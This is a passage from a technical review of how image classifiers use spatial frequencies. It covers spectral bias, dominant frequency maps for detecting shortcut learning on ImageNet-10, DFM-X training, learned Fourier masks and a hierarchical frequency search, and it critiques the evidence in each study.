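Small trained filters added an energy peak at high frequencies while keeping the pixels close to the originals. The original low frequencies were then restored. In one dataset, all classes shared the same filters, so the added energy was of little use for identifying the class. In the other, each class had its own filters, so the added energy identified the class in both training and test images. The two datasets had the same target spectrum.

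A network trained on each dataset was tested on high-pass filtered images from the same dataset, with all frequencies inside a radius of 12 removed. Accuracy was 68.2% with class-specific filters and 15.5% with shared filters, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and testing. The shared-filter result indicates that extra energy at high frequencies was not enough to make them useful for classification.

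The distribution of energy across frequencies did affect what the networks responded to early in training. Lin and colleagues calculated how much a small change to each part of the spectrum would alter the network's error. In ordinary training, this sensitivity was at first greatest at low frequencies, then shifted to high ones within about 20 epochs. With either set of filters, the pattern over the first three epochs resembled the energy distribution of the altered images, whether or not the extra energy predicted the class. Sensitivity is only an indirect sign of learning, because a network can react to a frequency without using it to classify correctly.

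The training images were made by combining the low frequencies of each image with the high frequencies of an image from a different class. Each mixture was given the label of the image that supplied the high frequencies, so that a network could use those frequencies to predict the label. To a person, the mixture looked like the image that supplied the low frequencies, so the label seemed wrong. The table compares a network trained on these mixtures with one trained on ordinary images, both tested on filtered photographs that had not been mixed.

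| Radius | Low-pass: ordinary | Low-pass: mixed | High-pass: ordinary | High-pass: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 10.0% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 76.3% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 64.2% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 40.0% | 11.4% | 11.1% |

At a radius of 12, the network trained on mixtures classified 64.2% of high-pass images correctly but did no better than chance on low-pass ones. Early in training, it was still most sensitive to low frequencies, although they no longer indicated the label. It then became most sensitive to high frequencies sooner than the ordinary network did. Lin and colleagues conclude that energy mainly affects the order of learning, while consistency within a class mainly affects which frequencies the trained network uses to distinguish classes.

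### Two meanings of frequency

A well-known result seems to conflict with the single-band experiment. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict a number instead of a class (regression). The target was the sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones were up to ten times as strong.

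The "frequency" in this result is a property of the function that the network learns, not of an image. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish image frequency, which is spatial frequency, from response frequency, which is how quickly the network's output changes as pixel values change. They found that networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also fitted low response frequencies first. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) reports the same order for a classification task with a known, wavy boundary between two classes, where the network's boundary was smooth at first and gained its finer bends later.

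Both kinds of frequency appear in a formula that Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, used to add noise to training labels:

$$S(X)=\alpha\bigl(1+\sin(2\pi f\,\langle X,F_k\rangle)\bigr).$$

The term $\langle X,F_k\rangle$ measures how much of the grating $F_k$ the image $X$ contains, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise. The image frequency $k$ is the fineness of the grating. The function frequency $f$ determines how often the noise rises and falls as the amount of that grating increases. A score that rises steadily with the amount of a very fine grating has a high image frequency and a low function frequency. A score that swings up and down as an image gets brighter has a low image frequency and a high function frequency.

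The single-band result is compatible with the regression result because the total energy in band 4 changes smoothly as the pixels change. A network could therefore learn a class from the highest image frequencies while still learning a low-frequency function of the pixels.

The two kinds of frequency can still interact. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues held $f$ fixed on CIFAR-10, networks learned the label noise most readily along gratings of low but nonzero image frequency. They suggest this may come from the strong low frequencies of photographs, the architecture, or both.

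### Theories of learning order

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, derived a similar role for dominant frequencies mathematically. They studied a simplified convolutional network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and no nonlinear steps. It learns the differences between the average images of the classes one pattern at a time, from broad distinctions to finer ones. When the patterns share no frequencies, the network's filter develops approximately as

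$$\frac{1}{2n\lambda}\,\frac{d|\hat k_j|^2}{dt}=|\hat k_j|^2\,|\hat\phi_j|\,(s-a).$$

Here $|\hat k_j|$ is the filter's strength at frequency $j$, $|\hat\phi_j|$ is the strength of that frequency in the pattern, $n$ is the image width and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The pattern's full strength is $s$, and $a$ is how much of it the network has learned. The filter's strength starts small at every frequency, but grows exponentially faster at the frequencies that are strongest in the pattern. Once this growth brings $a$ up to $s$, it stops, and the filter's strength at the weaker frequencies stays near zero.

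A network can learn either high or low frequencies first, but Pinson and colleagues note that low ones usually come first in practice, because broad differences in shape correspond to low frequencies. The theory depends on average images, so it cannot explain how a network learns a signal that disappears when the images of a class are averaged. The researchers also found that a deep nonlinear network reached a lower error than a linear one after learning the same patterns, so it must have learned something more.

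Part of that extra information may be phase, which determines where edges fall. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small network to distinguish image patches of cotton from those of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first it did about equally well on both, so it was using only magnitudes. Later it got worse on the swapped patches, which showed that it had begun to use phase.

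They also proved that phase can be very hard to learn on its own. In their artificial data, the two classes have the same average energy at every frequency and differ only in the phases at one frequency. If the spectrum is flat and an image has $N$ values, a single artificial neuron trained on one new example at a time learns nothing useful from far fewer than $N^3$ examples. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, $N^3$ is about 17 million, although the theorem gives only the growth rate with $N$, not an exact count.

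Real networks learn much faster than this, and the steep fall in energy with frequency seems to help. When Ricci and colleagues set all magnitudes in the texture patches to the same value, learning started much later. When they instead gave both classes the natural magnitudes of one class, learning sped up again, even though only phase could distinguish the classes. A ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet classes behaved similarly. The paper's calculations suggest that with a steeply falling spectrum the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than $N$, though this is a conjecture.

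Ricci and colleagues did not study whether networks learn low or high frequencies first. Their result suggests that ADCS, which compares only magnitudes, may describe what a network can use in its first few hundred training steps better than what a fully trained network uses.

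## Maps of the dominant frequencies for each class

ADCS compares the images of different classes without testing a network, so it cannot show which differences a network uses. Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested trained networks one frequency at a time. They used the results to make a dominant frequency map (DFM) for each class, a mask that keeps only the few frequencies that scored as most important to the network.

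### Making and testing a map

The method has five steps:

1. Take the images of one class and delete a single frequency from all three colour channels of each.
2. Measure how much the network's loss on these images rises.
3. Do the same for every other frequency, always starting from complete images.
4. Rank the frequencies by the rise in loss. The top 5% make up the class's DFM.
5. Apply this mask to the test images of every class and count how many the network assigns to the DFM's class.

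The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image to which the network gives the correct class with probability $p$ has a loss of $-\ln p$. If deleting one frequency lowers $p$ from 0.90 to 0.88, the loss rises by about 0.02. Averaged over the set $X_c$ of images of class $c$, the score of frequency $(u,v)$ is

$$s_c(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\bigl[\ell(x_{-(u,v)},c)-\ell(x,c)\bigr],$$

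where $\ell$ is the loss and $x_{-(u,v)}$ is the image without that frequency. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 of 50,176 coefficients.

The map determines only which positions in the spectrum are kept. Each test image keeps its own coefficients at those positions, so a dog image filtered with the zebra map contains only components of the original dog image. A high true positive rate (TPR) together with a high false positive rate (FPR) is treated as a sign of a frequency shortcut. Wang and colleagues suggest that thresholds could automate this decision but do not propose values.

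The same group published an earlier method in a workshop paper, *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2022). *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) describes that method as also testing frequencies one by one, but permanently deleting each frequency whose removal did not lower performance by more than a threshold, so that all later tests used images without it.

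The outcome therefore depends on the order of removal. If two frequencies carry the same information and the network needs only one, the method discards whichever it tests first, and the other then appears essential. The 2023 method avoids this by starting each test from complete images.

### Results on ImageNet-10

The ImageNet-10 test set has 50 images in each of its ten classes. A ResNet-18 classified 92% of the complete images correctly. When only the top 5% of frequencies remained, it still recognised 40 zebras, 40 Siamese cats and 27 container ships. It recognised at most 4 images in each of five other classes, including wagons and oxen.

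Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and three ResNet-18s trained with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Each ResNet-18 used a different method. AutoAugment applies combinations of changes that an algorithm selected, and AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image. The third method uses stylised images, in which new textures replace the original ones so that shape becomes a more reliable cue. Each network has its own maps. The table gives the TPR and FPR, in per cent, for the four classes in which the researchers found shortcuts with the top-5% maps.

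| Network | Airliner | Siamese cat | Zebra | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 / 0 | 80 / 4 | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 0 / 0 | 22 / 1 | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 8 / 1 | 34 / 3 | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 |
| ResNet-18, stylised images | 46 / 13 | 98 / 55 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| ResNet-50 | 54 / 22 | 42 / 4 | 16 / 5 | 70 / 23 |
| VGG-16 | 18 / 1 | 66 / 4 | 6 / 5 | 70 / 42 |

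Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary ResNet-18 uses shortcuts for zebras and container ships. They do not conclude this for Siamese cats, because the network classified few images from other classes as Siamese cats. They describe the container-ship shortcut as a texture and the stylised network's Siamese-cat shortcut as a shape.

Some differences in the table may be due to chance. With 50 images, a TPR of 54% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the ResNet-50 may not really recognise more filtered container ships than the ResNet-18 does.

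### Augmentation and larger networks

Changing the training method or the network changed which classes had apparent shortcuts but did not eliminate the shortcuts altogether. AugMix greatly reduced the TPR for zebras but raised it for container ships. Training on stylised images nearly eliminated both, but the network then classified more than half of the images from other classes as Siamese cats when they were filtered with the Siamese cat map. The ResNet-50 had a much lower TPR for zebras than the ResNet-18, but it had an apparent shortcut for airliners that the ResNet-18 lacked.

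AutoAugment seems to be the exception, with low rates throughout when the researchers kept the top 5% of frequencies. When they kept the top 10%, the network recognised 64% of zebras and 66% of Siamese cats, and its FPR for Siamese cats rose to 13%. It may have needed more frequencies than the other networks.

This dependence on map size matters when researchers use the test to rank training methods. In *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) averaged the TPR and FPR over all ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an average TPR of 28.6% and an average FPR of 4.1%. The corresponding figures were 24.2% and 4.6% with AugMix, and 25.0% and 9.0% with stylised images. He, Hu and colleagues conclude that both augmentations increase the use of shortcuts, but only the FPR supports this, because the average TPR fell.

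He and colleagues' own training method changes the spectra of training images in ways that raise the network's error. One part alters the strength of low frequencies, and another deletes frequencies the network is especially sensitive to. Together they lowered the averages to 21.2% and 3.0%, although each part alone raised the FPR above that of the ordinary network. The comparison leaves out AutoAugment, whose 2023 results average 7.2% and 1.1%, which would have put it well ahead of every method tested. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's robustness is still unexplored.

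### What the rates mean in numbers of images

An FPR can look small next to a TPR and still represent more images, because there are nine times as many images outside a class as in it. Precision takes this into account:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{50\times\text{TPR}}{50\times\text{TPR}+450\times\text{FPR}}.$$

| Network and map | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Siamese cat | 40 | 16 | 71% |
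| ResNet-18, zebra | 40 | 53 | 43% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 27 | 85 | 24% |
| Stylised network, Siamese cat | 49 | 246 | 17% |

The stylised network labelled 295 of the 500 filtered images as Siamese cats, but only 49 of them were. Labelling every image as a Siamese cat would give a TPR of 100% and a precision of 10%, so the network's 98% TPR is weak evidence that it can tell Siamese cats from other things in these images. The ordinary ResNet-18 recognised nearly as many Siamese cats and was right 71% of the time.

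The criterion for a shortcut is therefore easier to meet when the remaining frequencies separate the classes badly. If a pattern appeared in zebra images and no others in the dataset, the FPR would be close to zero, so a network could rely on the pattern completely and still not meet the criterion.

### Two explanations for a high false positive rate

Wang and colleagues believe a high FPR shows that the map's frequencies carry a cue for the class. For example, a network might associate stripes of a certain width with zebras. Other photographs contain weak traces of such stripes, which normally have little influence because stronger evidence points to the correct class. Once the filter removes that evidence, the network classifies these photographs as zebras because of the traces.

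Alternatively, the mask may make any image resemble the class. A filtered image is a sum of the few gratings that the mask lets through, so very different photographs can look alike after filtering. In the top-1% maps, the dominant frequencies mostly correspond to horizontal and vertical lines. Such a mask could turn many photographs into a loose grid, which a network might classify as a stack of containers. Some of the energy at these frequencies comes from false edges at the image's borders rather than from the object.

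A network may also have a default class for images without a recognisable cue. Shunxin Wang, the first author, reports in an undated poster, *Frequency Analysis of Neural Network*, that networks on the synthetic datasets labelled images with no special characteristics as the three-band class. If a network's default were "container ship", any mask that removed enough information would produce a high FPR for that class.

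One way to compare these explanations is to use maps of different sizes. The top-5% map contains every frequency in the top-1% map, so any cue in the smaller map is also in the larger one. The table shows how many images three networks assigned to a class as its map grew.

| Network and class | Images counted | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised network, ox | 50 oxen | 37 | 3 | 47 |
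| | 450 others | 181 | 23 | 174 |
| VGG-16, ox | 50 oxen | 38 | 11 | 5 |
| | 450 others | 160 | 67 | 51 |
| ResNet-18, zebra | 50 zebras | 19 | 40 | 45 |
| | 450 others | 37 | 53 | 52 |

The results for oxen are hard to explain by a cue alone. In the stylised network, correct and wrong answers fell together and then rose together, which suggests that the network was responding to a general appearance that the mask gave all the images. The VGG-16 recognised fewer oxen as it received more of their supposedly dominant frequencies. Extra frequencies can introduce cues for other classes, but that would suggest that the smaller maps lacked what the network normally uses.

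The zebra result fits a class cue better. As the map grew, the ResNet-18 recognised many more zebras but labelled few additional images of other things as zebras. The spectra also give some support to a cue for container ships, whose photographs have more energy than most at the frequencies of horizontal and vertical lines. Both explanations may be partly right, to degrees that vary by class.

Wang and colleagues report no control with random masks of the same size, which would help to separate the effect of the chosen frequencies from that of damage to the image. If a network also classified randomly masked images as "container ship", the label would reflect the damage rather than the chosen frequencies. The control would need to match the map's energy as well as its number of coefficients, because in an image that follows the power law, the lowest 5% of frequencies hold about 70% of the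 energy, while a random 5% hold about 5% on average.

### Stripes and horses

A cue that can trigger an answer in a filtered image may not be the one a network relies on in ordinary images. In an example closer to ordinary use, Wang and colleagues' network labelled a picture of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence, but classified a horse as an ox. When the researchers blended the two pictures, the network's confidence in "zebra" increased. They conclude that the network uses the texture of zebras and almost ignores their shape.

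The clothing shows that stripes can be enough for a zebra classification without a zebra's body. The blended picture is less clear evidence. If its zebra score was higher than the horse's, the added stripes explain the increase. If it was also higher than the score for the clothes, the horse's shape must have contributed, contrary to the conclusion. More pictures of the same animal with and without stripes would give a better estimate of how much each feature matters.

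### Applying one network's maps to another

Wang and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts transfer between networks. They trained ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet-10 and tested it on images filtered with the maps of the stylised ResNet-18. The transformer had a TPR of 82% and an FPR of 22% for Siamese cats, and 92% and 25% for container ships. The researchers conclude that it can exploit shortcuts that the ResNet-18 learned.

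The container-ship result does not support that conclusion. With the map the researchers had made for it, the stylised ResNet-18 recognised only 3 of 50 container ships, so it had no shortcut to transfer. The transformer recognised 46 with the same map. The map had evidently kept enough information to identify most container ships, but the ResNet-18 could not use it.

Across all ten classes, the transformer's average TPR was 46%, compared with 25% for the stylised network on its own maps. The average FPRs were almost the same, at about 9%. The transformer may therefore simply tolerate missing frequencies better. Testing it on random masks, or on maps for other classes, would show whether these maps mattered.

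### A test on related classes

To test how shortcuts affect the classification of unfamiliar images, Wang and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-SCT (for "shortcut tests"). It has ten classes, each related to one in ImageNet-10, with 70 images per class. The images come in seven styles: art, cartoons, DeviantArt pictures, paintings, sculptures, sketches and toys. The networks can only choose from the ImageNet-10 labels, so an answer is correct if it names the related class. For instance, a horse should be labelled a zebra, and a fishing vessel a container ship.

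The researchers chose the pairs to separate texture from shape. Horses have a zebra's shape without the stripes. Fishing vessels have textures similar to those of container ships but somewhat different shapes, and tabby cats have the same shape as Siamese cats. If the maps show what the networks rely on, the networks should fail on horses and do relatively well on the other two classes.

The ordinary ResNet-18 had an average TPR of 37%. It scored 3% on horses (2 of 70 images), 43% on fishing vessels and 61% on fire trucks, the counterpart of trailer trucks. Wang and colleagues think the stripe shortcut lowered the score on horses. They think the network only appears to generalise to fishing vessels, because the texture is familiar. They consider the fire truck result real generalisation because they found no shortcut for trailer trucks.

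The horse result would be the same without any shortcut, because a network that had learned everything about zebras, including their shape, should still not label a horse as a zebra. The scores also don't vary with the maps from network to network. The stylised network had almost no zebra shortcut by the researchers' test, with a TPR of 6% on the filtered images, yet it labelled none of the 70 horses as zebras. Zebras drawn without stripes would be a better test, because their correct label would still be "zebra".

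The above-average scores do not confirm the maps either, because the researchers use the maps to interpret them, attributing one such score to a shortcut and another to the absence of one. The stylised network had the highest score on fishing vessels, 64%, although it recognised very few container ships from their dominant frequencies. The paper describes tabby cats as above average, but their scores were below average in five of the six networks, including the ordinary ResNet-18, at 27%. Only the stylised network, where the Siamese-cat shortcut was supposed to be strongest, scored above average on them, by less than one percentage point.

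Filtering the new images with the top-5% maps gives more direct evidence, which favours the idea that masks create a resemblance. The table shows how many images the networks assigned to the original class.

| Network and map | Related class | All other images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 9 of 70 horses | 56 of 630 |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 15 of 70 fishing vessels | 214 of 630 |
| Stylised network, Siamese cat | 65 of 70 tabby cats | 469 of 630 |

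Filtering raised the number of horses that the ResNet-18 labelled as zebras from 2 to 9, although filtering cannot give a horse a zebra's coat. With the container-ship map, the network labelled 34% of unrelated images as container ships, compared with 21% of fishing vessels. If fishing vessels shared the texture that the network uses to recognise container ships, their rate should have been the higher one. The stylised network labelled three quarters of the unrelated images as Siamese cats, so its precision for that class was 12%, barely better than if it had labelled every image a Siamese cat.

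### Limits of removing one frequency at a time

A ranking based on single removals can miss frequencies that matter jointly. Suppose a network needs at least one of two frequencies to recognise a class. Removing only one hardly changes the loss, so both receive low scores and the map may omit them. The 2022 method, despite its dependence on order, would have kept one of the two.

The opposite problem arises when frequencies are useful only in combination. A network might need a hundred frequencies at once to recognise a wheel. Deleting any one of them would then raise the loss, but a map with only sixty of them may be useless. Each score measures the effect of deleting one frequency while keeping all the others, whereas the test keeps only 5% of the frequencies. This may be why the maps for wagons and several other classes retained almost nothing that the networks could recognise. Searching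 for whole sets of frequencies, for example hierarchically, addresses this problem more directly.

The ranking also depends on how strong each frequency is in the photographs. When the change is small, deleting a coefficient raises the loss by roughly the coefficient's strength times the network's sensitivity to that frequency. Strong coefficients, which are mostly at low frequencies, can therefore rank highly even if the network is not especially sensitive to them. At most high frequencies, deleting one coefficient changes the image so little that the scores may be too small to rank reliably from a limited number of images.

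The method is also slow. Testing 50,176 frequencies on 50 images from each of ten classes requires about 25 million classifications, and 1,000 classes would require 2.5 billion. Şirin and colleagues consider such analyses too computationally demanding and instead remove whole diagonals of the discrete cosine transform. A 224 by 224 pixel image has only 447 diagonals. But each diagonal includes horizontal, vertical and slanting patterns, so removing one cannot show, for instance, that a network depends on vertical lines but not on horizontal ones.

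### Training with the maps

DFM-X uses the maps to change how a network trains. In each epoch, it selects a fixed percentage of the training images at random and filters each one with the map of a randomly chosen class. If the map belongs to the image's own class, the image stays as it is. Otherwise the training image becomes

$$\hat{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl[\mathcal{F}[x]\odot \text{DFM}_k\bigr],$$

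where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\odot$ multiplies the spectrum by the mask and $k$ is the other class. The label does not change. A truck may thus appear with only the dominant frequencies of ships, and the network has to learn that these frequencies do not always mean "ship".

Wang and colleagues made the maps from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used the 2022 method rather than the later ranking, and required that performance on a class fall by no more than 30% when only its dominant frequencies remained. The frequencies in each map therefore have to be enough to classify most images of the class, which is not required of the top-5% maps.

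The researchers then trained new networks and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The percentage after "DFM-X" in the table is the share of training images selected for filtering.

| Network | Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 92.2% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-18 | DFM-X, 50% | 92.1% | 81.4% |
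| ResNet-18 | AugMix | 93.4% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-18 | AugMix and DFM-X, 50% | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 93.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-34 | DFM-X, 30% | 93.8% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-34 | AugMix | 92.2% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-34 | AugMix and DFM-X, 30% | 93.5% | 86.4% |

DFM-X improved accuracy on corrupted images by 2 to 4 points with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. AugMix alone helped more, and combining the two helped most. DFM-X also made the networks somewhat more resistant to adversarial attacks. Under a ten-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 45.9% with DFM-X and 38.4% without it.

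Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to the use of a wider range of frequencies. But other kinds of filtered training also make networks more robust. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a plain low-pass filter raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by almost 6 points, without using any information about shortcuts. DFM-X may work for a similar reason, because it exposes the network to images with many different parts of the spectrum missing. Training with random masks of the same size would show how much the choice of frequencies adds. Wang and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the new networks have fewer shortcuts. Computing new maps for these networks and repeating the TPR and FPR test would help answer this.

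## Searching for sets of frequencies that act together

A network may depend on a group of frequencies even though deleting any one of them has no effect. In the simplest case, two cues are redundant. Suppose a network recognises zebras by their stripes. Sharp-edged stripes of equal width produce energy at the frequency of the stripes (A) and at three times that frequency (B), and either is enough for recognition. A third frequency (C) carries weak evidence from the background. The table gives invented figures for a typical zebra image.

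| Frequencies deleted | Probability of "zebra" | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.25 |

A ranking based on single deletions puts C first and A and B last, although the network can hardly recognise zebras when A and B are both deleted. Finding such a pair requires deleting both members together, but testing every pair is impractical because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 coefficients and so about 1.26 billion pairs. A group may also have far more than two members.

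Shapley values, from game theory, divide credit among features that act jointly. They average the contribution of each feature over every order in which the features could be added. A comes before B in half of these orders and gets all the credit for the stripes in those, so A and B each end up with half. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) applies the idea to Fourier coefficients and groups them into bins to reduce the computation. Without such shortcuts, the method requires too much computation to be practical. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it would take years for a single dataset in some cases.

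### Learned Fourier masks

A cheaper approach is to adjust all the entries of a mask at once. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, trained a network, froze its weights and placed an adjustable mask $M$ in front of it. The mask multiplies the spectrum of each image $x$, which gives a filtered image $\bar x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}[M\odot\mathcal{F}x]$. The researchers then looked for the mask that minimises

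$$\sum_{x}e^{[\ell(\bar x,y)-\ell(x,y)]^2}+\lambda\|M\|_1,$$

where $\ell$ is the network's loss and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is smallest when filtering leaves the loss unchanged. It equals 1 for an image whose loss stays the same, 2.7 if the loss changes by 1, and 55 if it changes by 2. The second term adds up the absolute values of the mask's entries, so it pushes every entry towards zero unless the network needs it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

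In the zebra example, this method would keep one of the two stripe frequencies, because removing both would raise the loss sharply, but it would not need to keep both. A learned mask therefore shows one set of frequencies that is enough for the network, but frequencies outside it may still affect the network's decisions on whole images.

Karantzas and colleagues used grayscale versions of 6,644 ImageNet photographs from five classes. They trained five copies of VGG-11, a convolutional network. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and the other three trained on randomly rescaled, shifted or rotated images. The researchers then learned one mask for each network from the 1,934 images held out of training. The masks left the networks' performance unchanged.

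The adversarially trained network's mask had more weight at low frequencies than the ordinary network's, which agrees with Zhang and Zhu's results from low-pass images. The increase was larger in some directions of the spectrum than in others, a difference that a circular filter cannot detect. Rescaling the training images also moved the mask towards low frequencies, rotating them moved it towards high frequencies, and shifting them had a mixed effect. These comparisons used only one small dataset and one architecture.

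### Masks fitted to a single image

Karantzas and colleagues also learned a separate mask for each image that the ordinary network classified correctly. These masks kept so few frequencies that the filtered images looked like textures in which a person could not recognise the object, yet the network still classified them correctly. When the researchers instead removed the frequencies in each mask, people could still recognise the images, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%.

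The researchers conclude that a few frequencies determine each decision and that these are the ones the network uses. The 45% fall is evidence that the frequencies matter, but the network still classified more than half of the images correctly without them, whereas guessing among five classes would be right about 20% of the time. For those images, the "essential" frequencies were enough to identify the class but not necessary.

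Fitting a mask to one image raises another problem, which whole-dataset masks avoid. The fitting procedure uses the correct label, so the choice of frequencies can itself carry information about the class. Identifying one of five classes takes less than three bits of information, and a mask has thousands of entries. Karantzas and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate the masks by class without seeing the images, but could not do so after they shuffled the labels. They take this as evidence that each class has its own important frequencies, but the same result would also be expected if the fitting procedure had built a pattern that triggers the correct label.

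The same doubt applies to their result on adversarial images. When they filtered an adversarial image with the original image's mask, the network classified it correctly again. The mask may have removed the attack's frequencies, or it may have pushed the network towards the class it was made for. Applying one image's mask to images of other classes would distinguish these explanations.

Liu and colleagues use a faster method to choose frequencies for a single image. They leave the network fixed and adjust the image by gradient descent to lower the loss. They then compare the spectra of the adjusted and original images and give a high score to frequencies that the adjustment preserved. On ImageNet, 4% of the frequencies were enough for a vision transformer to classify 80% of the images correctly. Here too, the loss influences which frequencies the method selects, so the small number needed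 may partly reflect how well the method fits a mask to each image.

Liu and colleagues argue that deleting a frequency is cleaner than deleting a pixel. A deleted pixel must still have some colour, whereas setting a coefficient to zero removes one grating and leaves the others unchanged. But the resulting image may still be unlike those the network was trained on. Jo and Bengio's random mask removed only a tenth of the coefficients but more than doubled an ordinary network's error.

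### Dividing the spectrum into smaller and smaller patches

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* introduces a search that makes one mask per class instead of one per image. Its authors, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, wanted to apply the idea of dominant frequency maps to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, for which deleting one frequency at a time is too slow. Their hierarchical search works as follows:

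1. Divide the spectrum into a grid of 4 by 4 patches.
2. Choose 60% of the patches at random, delete the rest of the spectrum from the images, and measure the network's loss on each class. Do this for many random choices.
3. For each class, keep the subsets of the spectrum that gave the lowest loss.
4. Halve the patch size and choose 60% of the smaller patches from the part of the spectrum that remains.
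5. Continue in this way for six stages. The surviving frequencies form the map for the class.

Each stage keeps 60% of what the previous one left, so the share of the spectrum that remains at the end is

$$0.6^6\approx 0.047,$$

or about 5%. On ImageNet, the researchers tried 5,500 masks in each run.

| Stage | Share of spectrum left | Masks tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 500 |
| 2 | 36% | 500 |
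| 3 | 22% | 500 |
| 4 | 13% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 8% | 1,000 |
| 6 | 5% | 2,000 |

This search can find the redundant stripe frequencies in the zebra example. If A and B lie in different patches, a random choice of 60% of the patches has about an 84% chance of keeping at least one of them. Choices that drop both have a much higher loss, so the search rejects them.

The search can also miss useful sets of frequencies. It never restores a discarded patch, and the first stage discards about six of the sixteen large patches, so a network that needed a few frequencies from every patch would lose some of them immediately. The first stage also tries only 500 of the 8,008 ways to choose ten patches from sixteen. The final map is therefore a good set of frequencies for the class, but not necessarily the best one.

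### Cost and stability

One run on ImageNet takes about 220 hours, or nine days. The researchers estimate that deleting one frequency at a time would take 8,500 hours, almost a year.

They used a four-stage search on CIFAR-10 and tested how much a smaller search would miss. The largest version tried 15,000 masks and the smallest only 70. The smallest still found most of the shortcuts that the largest found, provided the threshold for calling something a shortcut was low.

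Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio ran the search on ImageNet three times with different random choices. The search gave similar results for weak shortcuts, but they acknowledge that a run may overlook some strong ones. They also tracked the lowest loss as the number of masks grew. In the first two stages, 500 masks were clearly enough. From the third stage on, the runs differed more, although trying more masks no longer lowered the loss much.

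Across five further runs on CIFAR-10, the maps for a class differed, but images filtered with them showed similar textures. The researchers conclude that a shortcut corresponds to a visual pattern that several sets of frequencies can produce, rather than to one fixed set. They compared the textures by eye, so the degree of similarity is uncertain. If they are right, a map is one of many that would work about equally well, and the exact positions of its frequencies mean little.

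### Comparison with single-frequency maps

For the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-10, the hierarchical search found maps with a true positive rate (TPR) of at least 60% for six of the ten classes. The earlier maps, which Wang and colleagues made in 2023 by deleting one frequency at a time, reached that level for two classes. The table shows the TPRs of the ResNet-50 on whole images and on images filtered with each kind of map.

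| Class | Whole images | Single-frequency map | Hierarchical map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 90% | 54% | 100% |
| Wagon | 78% | 0% | 6% |
| Hummingbird | 86% | 0% | 30% |
| Siamese cat | 94% | 42% | 94% |
| Ox | 86% | 0% | 76% |
| Golden retriever | 82% | 20% | 46% |
| Tailed frog | 78% | 0% | 46% |
| Zebra | 94% | 16% | 78% |
| Container ship | 94% | 70% | 82% |
| Trailer truck | 80% | 10% | 8% |

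Average accuracy is 57% with the hierarchical maps and 21% with the single-frequency maps. This strongly suggests that deleting frequencies one at a time misses those that are useful together. Oxen are the clearest case, since the network recognised none with the single-frequency map and 76% with the hierarchical one.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio also conclude that the new search is better at finding shortcuts. The search selects masks that give a low loss for a class, so a high TPR is close to what it is designed to produce. The comparison shows that the search finds small sets of frequencies that are enough for the network to identify the class, but not whether the network uses those sets when it classifies whole images.

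### Results on all 1,000 classes

The researchers applied the search to four networks trained on the full ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B, and CCT, a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers. They counted a class as subject to a shortcut if the network's TPR on images filtered with the class's map reached a threshold. The table gives the number of such classes at several thresholds.

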